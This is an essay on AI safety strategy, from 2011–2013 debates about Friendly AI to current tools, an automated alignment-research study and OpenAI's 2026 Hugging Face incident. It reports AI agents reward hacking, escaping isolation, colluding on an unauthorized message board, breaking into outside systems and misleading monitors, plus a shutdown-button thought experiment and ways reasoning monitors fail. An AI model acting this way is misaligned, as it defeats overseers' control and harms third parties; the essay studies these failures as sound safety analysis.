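Tallinn agreed that a team with such tools might think about AGI better than the institute could. But he said nobody could assume such a team would appear, just as nobody should assume that an asteroid will hit the earth this afternoon. He added that the developers of narrow AI he had met were usually unaware of the safety problem, so it was unclear who would use the tools to work on it. He gave AGI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within two decades (by 2031), and thought it was too dangerous to wait for such a large and irreversible event.

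Karnofsky didn't find that estimate unreasonable. When he called AGI "far" away, he meant that many revolutionary narrow AIs would come first, even if all this happened within 20 years. His argument depends less on when AGI arrives than on how much time passes between the tools and AGI. Saving five weeks is trivial if researchers have years to use the new tool, but it could be decisive if they have only a month. The argument also requires that someone wants to do the work during that time and knows which questions to ask.

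A year later Karnofsky argued that even a finished theory would not be good enough. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he supposed that the institute had built an AGI, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that its goals were Friendly. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. In his view, switching on the AGI would be the world's largest bet on a complicated theory that nobody had tested by experiment.

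He quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers, even after decades of practice, often prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" wrongly. One reader answered that not trying to build a Friendly AI would be even worse, because an unfriendly one would then be almost certain. Another asked who had ever proposed not testing. But Karnofsky's complaint was that a theorist without a design has nothing to test.

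### Safety from the ground up

When the argument resumed in October 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making an AGI safe by handing its builders a set of results thirty years later. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he thought the builders would have to work with safety in mind "from the ground up". Luke Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about a system's behavior choose a very different architecture from those who just want to solve a problem with as little effort as possible.

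Yudkowsky thought some parts of the machine didn't have to meet this standard. If one part proposes mathematical proofs and another checks them, it doesn't matter how the first part finds them, as long as it isn't a hostile superintelligence that can break out and destroy the rest. Engineers can see from a safe architecture where they have this freedom. He thought they could also use pieces of a messy AI in a Friendly one, but probably couldn't add Friendliness to the messy AI as a whole. He estimated that getting the goals right was only 10 percent of the work, and that the other 90 percent was building the rest of the machine so that those goals would keep working as it improved itself.

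He gave two technical reasons for this. One was context change, which can make an AI's good record misleading once it becomes more capable. The other was that an AI may rewrite itself many times, and a small chance of error in each rewrite can add up to near-certain failure.

### The AI that makes people smile

Yudkowsky's example of context change is an AI that seems to be trying to make people happy but is actually pursuing smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, and its programmers record ten thousand successes. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces. Its goal is the same throughout, and it achieves that goal both before and after it becomes powerful.

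Jacob Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI. Amodei thought it was strangely written, since it would need a very detailed picture of what makes people smile, yet its designers had given it an incredibly brittle goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, not only when an AI becomes superintelligent, so a system that judged things by surface features would break the first time a website changed its address, long before it could threaten anyone.

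Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood that a smiley face is not happiness, and that the programmers had made the mistake. They had never known the AI's goal and had only a record of what it did.

He also explained why an AI might correct its beliefs but not its goals. If it believes things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and it either corrects the belief or is scrapped. If somebody alters a tenth of its goals, the other nine tenths won't reveal the error, because "reality doesn't bite back". Amodei suggested that false beliefs would make many potentially world-ending AIs fail first, so there might be some correlation between being safe and working at all. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work to be safe, but can work without being safe.

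That seems a good answer to the charge that the smiling AI would be too stupid to function. But the example only works if the programmers get no warning. An AI that gained its powers slowly might start by flattering people, or paying them to smile, which would give its programmers a clue. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each a little bigger than the last, that people could plot on neat charts. He didn't, because he thought the worst problems would appear only after an AI had started to improve itself very quickly.

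### A billion changes

Suppose an AI rewrites part of itself *n* times, and each change independently has a chance *p* of permanently distorting its goals. The chance that the goals survive one change is 1 − *p*, so the chance that they survive all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small.

| Chance of failure at each change | Goals survive 1,000 changes | 1 million changes | 1 billion changes |
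|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | almost 100% | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

When Yudkowsky made this argument online, he assumed a billion changes and said that *any* independent chance of failure would add up to near-certain failure. This is a slight exaggeration, as the bottom row shows. But for a 99 percent chance of surviving a billion changes, *p* must be no more than about 1 in 100 billion. To confirm this by testing alone, with the usual 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 300 billion trials without a failure. Even then, they would know only about changes like the ones they had tested.

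Yudkowsky's solution was to stop the failures from being independent. Suppose the AI uses a single method to approve every change to itself, including changes to the method. If the method is sound, every change is safe. If there is a 10 percent chance that it is flawed, the goals have at least a 90 percent chance of surviving, whether there is one change or a billion. Yudkowsky thought something like mathematical proof could be that method, because a computer chip is predictable enough to prove things about, even though the outside world is not.

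This replaces a billion chances of a flaw with one, but Wei Dai's point about cryptography is a reason to think that the remaining chance is large.

The arithmetic is correct, but it may not describe the machine that somebody builds. It doesn't apply if people can notice a distorted goal and restore an earlier version, because the damage is then not permanent. It also doesn't apply if each change is much safer than the last. If *p* starts at 1 percent and halves every time, the goals have about a 98 percent chance of surviving however many changes follow. And a system that rewrites itself only a few times, with people checking each new version, may never come near a billion changes. Steinhardt said that self-modification was one useful way to look at AI, but could quite possibly be the wrong one.

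### Could safety come later?

Steinhardt described a sliding scale rather than a choice between safety from the start and no safety at all. Building safety in from the beginning takes the least technical research, but somebody has to persuade the people who build AI to do it. With more research, engineers could add safety later, even to a system whose designers had not given it much thought. On this view, Yudkowsky's claim was right about what was possible with the knowledge of 2013, but further research could make it less and less true.

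Amodei asked at what level the overall goal starts to matter. If engineers built an AI by fitting together eighty modules like Lego bricks, he did not see why they would have to design the lowest-level ones with safety in mind. He accepted that a vision module might make mistakes that nobody understood, but he thought an AI clever enough to be dangerous would probably also be clever enough to understand the module's limits.

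Karnofsky wanted to wait for what he called the right laboratory, in which researchers could experiment on a working AI instead of reasoning from theory alone. He thought people had essentially no chance of achieving Friendliness without better AI to help them, and that it might remain almost impossible even with that help, so he was no more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's approach to building a theorem-prover without understanding how an ideal one would work with unlimited computing power. He wanted to know exactly which problem he was solving before settling for an approximation.

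One problem they discussed suggests that theorists could find real difficulties before anyone has a design for AGI. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible and has a shutdown button. Pressing the button would leave the stack lower, so the AI has a reason to block anyone who reaches for it. Steinhardt first proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this is a property of the computer the AI runs on, and that the AI would build itself a computer without the check as soon as it could. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that stacks as many blocks as it can, on condition that the button always works. He agreed that this AI would still block people from reaching the button, because the button would work even if nobody could reach it.

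But the puzzle is about an AI that weighs every action by its consequences for a fixed goal. Steinhardt said this relied on strong assumptions about what an AI would look like, and he disagreed with them. He also thought it was too early to work on the hard version of the problem, because solving it depended on several other unsolved problems. This is a more technical form of Amodei's 2011 doubt that the concepts would fit whatever people built.

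Yudkowsky likewise admitted it was entirely possible that the institute's best-known mathematical problem, the "Löbian obstacle", would never arise in a real AI. The problem is, roughly, that an AI that reasons by formal proof can't fully trust a successor that uses the same rules of proof. He valued it mainly because it was precise enough for other people to work on.

Steinhardt expected ordinary commerce to produce some of the safety research. As customers asked for things that are hard to specify by hand, companies would need new ways to give an AI its goals. In one existing approach, a person drives a car and a program infers what the driver wants, for example that smooth roads are good and driving fast on slippery ones is bad. Yudkowsky asked whether the program had worked out for itself what "slippery" means. It hadn't, because people had labelled the roads in advance. He expected commercial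 AI to stay well below the human level of abstraction and then suddenly jump past it.

They also disagreed about how much would be left to do after such a jump. Steinhardt thought a very capable AI would form a concept of what people really want, if only to predict them, but that nothing would connect this concept to its actions. Adding safety later might then mean connecting the two. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would have the concept. To predict people, an AI needs to know what they will agree to, including every trick that would get them to agree. An AI that wants only paperclips has no reason to work out what a person would choose if losses didn't affect them more than equal gains.

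### Building and learning together

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked on OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, rejected both pure theory and waiting. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they argued that nobody was likely to find a way to guarantee a Friendly AI. A proof would probably need major advances in mathematics, a formal definition of Friendliness, and perhaps a formal description of the physical world the AI acts in. They proposed to improve the odds instead, for example by keeping people closely involved while an AGI makes its first improvements to itself. They expected to revise these ideas heavily as AGI progressed, so they wanted progress to be slow enough to allow it.

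Their most surprising advice was to develop AGI sooner. Turning the same ideas into a working system takes longer on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022, so an early start gives people more time to learn between stages. If everyone waits, computers may become so powerful that a careless group can rush through all the stages. The argument is serious, but it also favored people who were already building an AGI. It fails if early success attracts so much money and talent that progress speeds up anyway.

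Goertzel and Pitt also considered an "AGI Nanny", a machine at least as intelligent as a human that would police the world and prevent anyone from creating a more advanced AGI until people understood the subject better. They saw that it would be hard to put such a machine in power ethically, and that it might behave unpredictably. The nanny would also have to be safe before anyone gave it that much power.

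Pei Wang (2012), an AGI researcher at Temple University, went further in a written dialogue with Muehlhauser, arguing that people had no chance of knowing how to make an AGI safe until they knew how to build one. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. An adaptive system derives new goals from its experience, so its designers can't settle its behaviour by choosing its first goals. He compared them to parents, who can't be required to have only babies who will never become criminals. He therefore thought a friendly AI would result mainly from proper education rather than proper design, and that people would learn how to teach such systems mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs".

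Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AGI might change its methods as it learned but would protect its final goals, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal of making paperclips. He also said that most of the open problems on his list didn't require a design. One is that people don't know what they want, which philosophers could work on without a computer. Wang was not persuaded, and said that even an AI with perfect goals can do harm out of ignorance in a new situation.

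Wang's comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because a baby is born with a human brain, which makes it responsive to praise and to other people's pain. Good parenting would not make a crocodile responsive to either. If an AI needs something similar before education can work, somebody has to design it. But Muehlhauser's reply assumes that an AGI would have final goals separate from everything it learns, and whether it would depends on its design.

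### Imperfect safety for imperfect machines

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, worried that another team would build AGI before the institute did. A team that has to prove its design safe will probably be slower than one that will try anything, so the first AGI might well be a big, messy system like OpenCog. They wanted the institute to work on imperfect safety measures for such systems alongside its theory. Even a design proven safe would need those measures, because engineers always make compromises and mistakes when they implement a theory.

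They compared a 10 percent chance of achieving complete safety with a 40 percent chance of achieving measures that work 40 percent of the time. The first plan succeeds 10 percent of the time and the second 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The second plan is better as long as its measures work more than 25 percent of the time, because 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that *s* was about zero. He had seen many ideas that he was sure would fail but that their inventors gave a 40 percent chance of working. His example was the arithmetic of repeated changes, where someone satisfied with a rough 40 percent would never think hard enough to discover that the risk of disaster was almost 100 percent instead of 60. He advised people to pick a small part of the problem and solve it in a way that let them know they had solved it.

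Fox and Sotala had partly anticipated this, warning that people who say "99 percent" from intuition really mean something like 70. If Yudkowsky's near-certainty were lowered by the same amount, *s* would be about 30 percent, and the imperfect measures would be slightly better. That calculation is too neat to settle anything, but it shows how much the institute's strategy depended on extreme confidence about machines that didn't exist.

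One commenter recommended several layers of defence. If three layers each miss 30 percent of dangerous acts, and their failures are independent, only 2.7 percent of those acts get past all three. Another commenter expected a superhuman AI to find one flaw that got it past every layer, so the second and third would add almost nothing. Yudkowsky accepted that alarms like Tallinn's tripwires had some value as a fallback, since they might reveal an unsafe approach early enough for people to abandon it. But he thought the people who relied on them would instead fix whatever had set off the alarm and carry on.

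### What would a rough design change?

Most of these positions include a claim about what would happen once people had at least a rough idea of how to build AGI.

| Who | What they expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | New tools and experiments on working AI overtake the theory of 2011 before AGI arrives | Researchers with a working system still depend on the old theory, or have no time for experiments |
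| Amodei | "Friendly" and "unfriendly" probably don't describe what people build | Systems that fit the old categories well |
| Steinhardt | Companies find ways to give AI goals that nobody can write by hand | Capable commercial systems with handwritten goals |
| Yudkowsky | Nobody can make a finished AGI Friendly if its builders ignored safety | An AGI that people make reliably safe after building it |
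| Muehlhauser | Much of the early theory is useful for almost any design | A design for which most of his open problems don't arise |
| Goertzel and Pitt | More money goes to AGI ethics once AGI shows exciting abilities | Impressive systems and still little money for ethics |
| Wang | People learn to make AGI safe mainly by teaching early versions | Safety that comes mainly from fixed goals or proofs |

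Yudkowsky's prediction is the hardest to check in time. If engineers add safety to a system of modest ability and it behaves well, he can say that the context has not changed yet. But he also made predictions that people could check sooner. When Steinhardt couldn't name anyone working on how an AI should acquire its goals, Yudkowsky said he believed this would still be true 30 years later, in 2043. Amodei, by contrast, had suggested that there might be a turning point when people agreed that AI was imminent and began to take its safety seriously.

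They also disagreed about whether people would understand the machines they built. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers look for a method that works, then try to understand it, and use it anyway if that turns out to be hard. Steinhardt thought that getting a method to work and understanding it go together, because nobody can debug a program without some idea of what it is doing. Yudkowsky believed that neural networks, the least transparent method they discussed, had "lost". Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing around. Since they disagreed about which methods were winning in 2013, it's not surprising that they couldn't agree on how anyone would build AGI.

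Amodei said the whole debate depended on transparency. If people could read an AI's plans, the programmers in Yudkowsky's example would discover that their machine's goal was smiles, and could change that goal while the machine was still weak. Yudkowsky didn't think transparency alone would be enough. But he said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because seeing what was going on inside the machine was easier than he had thought.

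## What did a working design change in the safety toolkit?

In November 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might already have a rough design for AGI. He called a system "prosaic AGI" if it could replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Engineers would build it from known learning methods, a great deal of computing power and a lot of trial and error. If that was possible, safety researchers could take the learning systems of the day, assume far more powerful versions, and try to work out how to align those, instead of theorising without a design or waiting for one.

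Christiano gave prosaic AGI more than a 10 percent chance, which was enough for him to make it the main focus of research. This was partly because he thought an hour of safety work mattered perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived that soon was more likely to be prosaic. He also expected any other kind of AGI to share many techniques with prosaic AGI.

He disagreed with people who thought it was too early because nobody knew the details. He argued that knowing them in advance speeds up the work by at most a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely possibility. If four designs are equally likely, a researcher who picks one to study for a year has a one in four chance of picking the right one, so knowing the right design beforehand would make the year four times as valuable on average. This limit is only useful if people can list the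 possible designs. If they can't, as in Karnofsky's example of planning Facebook before the computer existed, *p* may be close to zero and the limit very high.

Christiano assumed that reinforcement learning would be the main way to train such a system and that building it wouldn't teach people how to align it. He thought having an AGI to experiment on might make researchers several times as efficient, but he didn't expect it to lead them to a solution if they had no idea how to proceed. His example was an automated company that learns to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also extort its rivals and manipulate governments, and its owners would have no ready way to give it an aim they couldn't measure.

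Some researchers at MIRI thought nobody could align a prosaic AGI without first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that showing a problem has no solution is very hard, because the claim covers every method anyone might invent. If they were right, he wanted to find out early, since people would then have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's more specific complaint was that Christiano reasoned as if training a system to do something produces a system that does it. Yudkowsky thought it produces a system that mostly does it, with strange exceptions.

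Taylor et al. (2016), a group at MIRI, also proposed research on aligning machine-learning systems. They required solutions to work on systems much more capable than today's, so a solution shouldn't depend on a system never discovering a certain fact or thinking of a certain strategy.

Christiano later ran the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models (Filan 2021). These models have so far been prosaic in his sense. But they learned first by predicting text, with reinforcement learning added later, and much of the present safety toolkit relies on the text.

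### What the new tools rely on

An engineer can now tell a system what to do in ordinary language. Deep Blue could not have used the instruction "answer customers honestly, even if it costs us a sale." A language model was trained on so many uses of the word "honestly" that it can usually interpret the instruction as the engineer intended, even in cases the engineer didn't think of. This does much of what the first line of Karnofsky's program did, which was to turn a request into a goal.

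Because understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee obedience, engineers also train models on people's judgements. The model writes two replies to a request and a person picks the better one. A second network learns from many such choices to give each reply a score *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the chance to 88 percent. Engineers then adjust the model so that it writes replies with higher scores. Nobody has to define a good reply, as long as people can recognise one. Another language model can also judge the replies, which is much cheaper than using people.

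An AI judge needs a standard, and some companies write one down. An AI constitution describes in ordinary language how a model should behave. Anthropic has published one for Claude. A model can judge possible replies against the document, and engineers can use those judgments as training data.

Engineers can also look inside the network. Every fragment of text produces a long list of numbers in each layer, and some concepts correspond to consistent patterns in those numbers. For example, researchers can record the numbers while a model flatters users and again while it answers frankly, then subtract the second average from the first to get a direction that roughly represents flattery. They can measure how far a new reply lies along that direction, or push the numbers the opposite way while the model writes.

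Finally, many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another model can read it and may find a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. Nobody in 2011 could have counted on an AI that thinks in English. Amodei had said that the argument over the machine that pursues smiles depended on transparency. Reading a model's written reasoning is an easy way to get some, but only if that reasoning reflects what produces the answer.

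### What the design closed off

Unlike Karnofsky's program, a language model contains no utility function that a programmer could read. Developers use a scoring formula in training, but only to adjust the network, and models with many different goals could score well on it. To find out what a trained model is trying to do, people have to observe it, ask it or interpret the billions of numbers inside it.

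This makes it much harder to use mathematical proof as Yudkowsky hoped. To prove that each change to itself will preserve its goal, an AI needs a precise statement of that goal. Engineers can prove limited facts about some networks, for example that a tiny change to an image won't alter a small network's answer, but they can't prove in the same way that a model will not deceive anyone.

A different design might not have solved the problem completely. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI safety. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If safety is such a property, no algorithm can correctly judge whether every program is safe. The paper adds that no algorithm can always determine whether a safe system will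 still be safe after it next modifies itself.

But Yudkowsky wanted engineers to build one particular machine so that a proof about it was possible, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet anyone can prove that a program that counts down from ten will stop. The harder problem for language models is that nobody built them with a proof in mind.

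The table shows which feature each tool relies on and what would happen to the tool in a system without that feature. Testing and isolation are older than language models, but developers still rely heavily on both.

| Tool | Feature it relies on | If the feature goes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in ordinary language | The system learned from human writing what people usually mean and how they respond to requests | The system might learn the language anyway, but have no tendency to comply |
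| Training on judgements | A judge can tell good output from bad, and training changes more than the behaviour the judge sees | The system learns to satisfy the judge |
| Written constitution | Both of the above | The document still records what people want, but has little effect on the system |
| Reading internal representations | Concepts form stable patterns that researchers can find | Researchers have to find them again, perhaps repeatedly |
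| Reading written reasoning | The system does its difficult thinking in words and doesn't disguise it | The tool is lost |
| Tests before release | The released system is the one that people tested | Results go out of date as the system learns |
| Isolation from other computers | The barriers hold against the system's abilities | People need stronger barriers or a weaker system |
| Proofs about an explicit goal | Somebody has written the goal as a formula | Already unavailable for language models, though another design might restore it |

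By Taylor et al.'s standard, reading a model's reasoning is among the least satisfactory tools in the long run. It works until the model has both a reason to hide its plans and the ability to hide them.

### Machines that do alignment research

Karnofsky predicted in 2011 that later tools would do safety research far more efficiently than people could at the time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested something close to this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), seeking power, inventing facts and reward hacking (exploiting a badly chosen measure of success).

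Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again for up to 48 hours. They could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

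Each method was scored by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. If a model behaved well in 40 percent of cases before training and 70 percent afterwards, the method closed (70 − 40)/(100 − 40), or half, of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which drops sharply when any one result is low. Closing 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap gives an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent. The experimenters also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

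The agents reduced all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For every failure, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison using Petri, a program that stages conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

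Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures these people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the processors that trained the models. A human researcher received $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for an idea.

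The comparison favored the agents, which saw their scores and tried again, while the people submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85 percent with 20 percent for human researchers, but the 20 percent is the average of six proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

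In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that model had received most of its normal alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That dataset contained about 2,400 examples, while Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat.

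The result matters because people may one day need to use a trusted, weaker AI to align a stronger, untrusted one. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index, about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The agent also trained directly against the Petri audit that measured its success, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to cover far more than ten failures.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. An agent can improve a score only after somebody has decided what counts as failure and built a way to measure it.

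Karnofsky was therefore right that such tools would be fast and would come before AGI, at least on a demanding definition of AGI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also report that agents outperformed human researchers, in their case at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Neither study comes close to Karnofsky's example of an AI that does philosophy at a superhuman level. Choosing which behaviour to worry about is closer to philosophy than improving a score is.

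He was less clearly right that the new tools would make earlier work pointless. Ninety-eight percent of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy built on one technique that people published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though they ran each version only once. But the useful earlier work was about language models and came long after 2011. Its usefulness is a reason to do research once there is a design to study, but it does little to vindicate the theory the Singularity Institute was developing without one.

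The monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). None of the 39 produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. Most of the cheating was mild, such as scoring the same model again in the hope of a luckier result, but a few agents tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans.

The monitors relied partly on the agents' written reasoning and could miss cheating that it didn't reveal, so 2.4 percent is a minimum. The true rate would be about 5 percent if they caught half of the cheating, and 24 percent if they caught a tenth. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

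### The Hugging Face incident

A month before that study came out, the same kind of toolkit had failed badly at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

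No person had told the agents to attack anyone. They were trying to pass a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

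The attack was an attempt to cheat, but it could not have raised most of the agents' scores. These agents already had the right answers and had read that the scorer would also check how they found them, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this.

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, refusal to give up on apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its researchers found that some of these became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Successful cheating had earned rewards, so training had probably reinforced it. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about Christiano, since OpenAI trained a system to solve problems and got one that mostly did, but sometimes in alarming ways.

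The agents' written reasoning contained many warning signs. One agent wrote that an attack on an outside company was arguably unauthorised, then added that it still had a goal to reach. When another hesitated for a similar reason, a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found much of this afterwards, when investigators knew what to look for. The first message on the board was posted on 12 May, and the security alert that led to the discovery came 68 days later, on 19 July.

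An internal team had noticed some of the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. A better monitor might not have helped in that case, because the necessary information existed but didn't reach the people who needed it.

The incident was a fair test of only part of the toolkit, because OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its released products have, to measure their full abilities. Still, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Better barriers might have contained the agents but would not have removed their tendency to look for a way around.

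The independent evidence is also limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes work by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI for the claim that the behaviour grew during training in May and June.

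OpenAI responded by promising stricter alignment requirements, stronger isolation and much more computing power for monitoring the models' reasoning. But in September it reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor, so the extra monitoring may reveal less. Astra is still a language model, so a safety tool can lose the feature it relies on even if the design doesn't change.

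### Byrnes on AI that works like a brain

Byrnes expects AGI to come from a design that lacks several of these features. His "brain-like AGI" would learn throughout its life, build its own model of the world, and plan towards whatever its rewards have trained it to value. It is a form of reinforcement learning, so it is closer to what Christiano had in mind in 2016 than to a chatbot.

*Foom and doom 1* describes a "key disanalogy" between this design and language models. Text prediction directly trains a language model to write the way people write, but a brain doesn't directly turn what it observes into a tendency to do the same. A child who hears an adult apologise learns what an apology is, but will apologise only if it seems worth doing. On Byrnes's view, a language model gets much of its decent behaviour by imitation, while a brain-like AGI would have to get it from its rewards.

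Training on human judgements would then become dangerous. If people punish the system whenever they catch it lying, it may come to value honesty, or it may learn only to avoid being caught, and people who see only its behaviour can't tell which has happened. Byrnes argued in a July 2025 post that rewards based only on visible behaviour would lead an AGI of this kind to scheme against its overseers.

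Most of the other tools would work less well too. A brain-like AGI would understand a constitution but might not care about it. It might have no written reasoning for researchers to read. Its internal patterns would change as it learned, so a map of them might be wrong within months.

Byrnes wants researchers to develop other tools, and in December 2025 he called for a new field of "reward function design". Humans show that some system of rewards can produce real concern for others, since most people would feel bad about betraying a friend even if nobody could ever find out. Byrnes studies how the brain produces such feelings, hoping that engineers could build something similar into an AGI. He answers the objection that a baby learns kindness only because it starts with a human brain by trying to find out which part of the brain makes that learning possible.

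Like the Singularity Institute in 2011, Byrnes is proposing safety research on a machine that nobody has built. In his FAQ, he asks people who would prefer to wait exactly what the warning would look like, how many years it would leave, and who would act on it. He is in a somewhat better position than the institute was, because people can study the human brain as a working example. But neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain works, so he could still spend years working from a wrong account of it.

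Readers of *Foom and doom 1* doubted that the new design would arrive in such a pure form. One pointed out that almost any design can combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Brains may not imitate as much as language models do, but engineers could give a brain-like system an enormous amount of imitation too, and it would probably work better. Another, who had modelled part of the brain, thought that language models mainly lacked an equivalent of the regions beneath the cortex. On that view, AGI would be a language model with extra parts.

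These objections matter for the toolkit because a mixture might keep some of the useful features. A system that first learned from human text would start with many human habits of speech and cooperation. It is unclear whether those habits would last once rewards began to shape its behaviour. The Hugging Face agents had also learned from human text, and that didn't stop them from cheating.

### How new would a new paradigm be?

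In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander responds to sceptics who say that AGI must be far away because language models can never become AGI. He grants the premise but rejects the conclusion. He describes the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, and the transformer, the kind of network that language models use, in 2017. He then asks how far back the common ancestor of language models and AGI is likely to be.

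He uses Lindy's law to estimate how long a new branch would take. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted *T* years should last about *T* more. In a common version, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three more years for something equally important is 9/12, which leaves a 25 percent chance that it arrives within three years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which is 16 years old, there is a 25 percent chance within about five years.

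The result depends heavily on which past advance the calculation counts from. If AGI needs only an advance as large as the chatbot training of 2022, the same rule gives a 25 percent chance within 16 months. If it needs something as basic as the neural network itself, which is about 70 years old, the period is 23 years. Alexander thinks the second case is unlikely, because the brain is itself a neural network. His argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from the need for a new paradigm that there is nothing to worry about for decades, but it doesn't identify the missing advance.

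Byrnes believes that no change to a language model's later training can make it truly keep learning. One Astral Codex Ten reader had taken this as a reason to think nobody could predict when AGI would arrive, but said Alexander's post had changed his mind. A second reader suspected the obstacle to lasting learning was mainly practical, since a model that learned separately inside each client's business would have to start again whenever its developer released an upgrade. Another thought the real problem would be slow learning, since nobody wants an assistant that needs a thousand demonstrations of a task.

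Alexander's post is about timing and doesn't discuss safety tools, but his tree is useful for thinking about them. If AGI branches off after deep learning and before language models, as Yann LeCun expects, researchers will still have a neural network whose internal numbers they can examine and adjust. But it may produce no written reasoning and have no inherited sense of how people respond to instructions. If AGI is a language model with lasting learning added, most of the tools will still work, but tests before release will lose much of their value.

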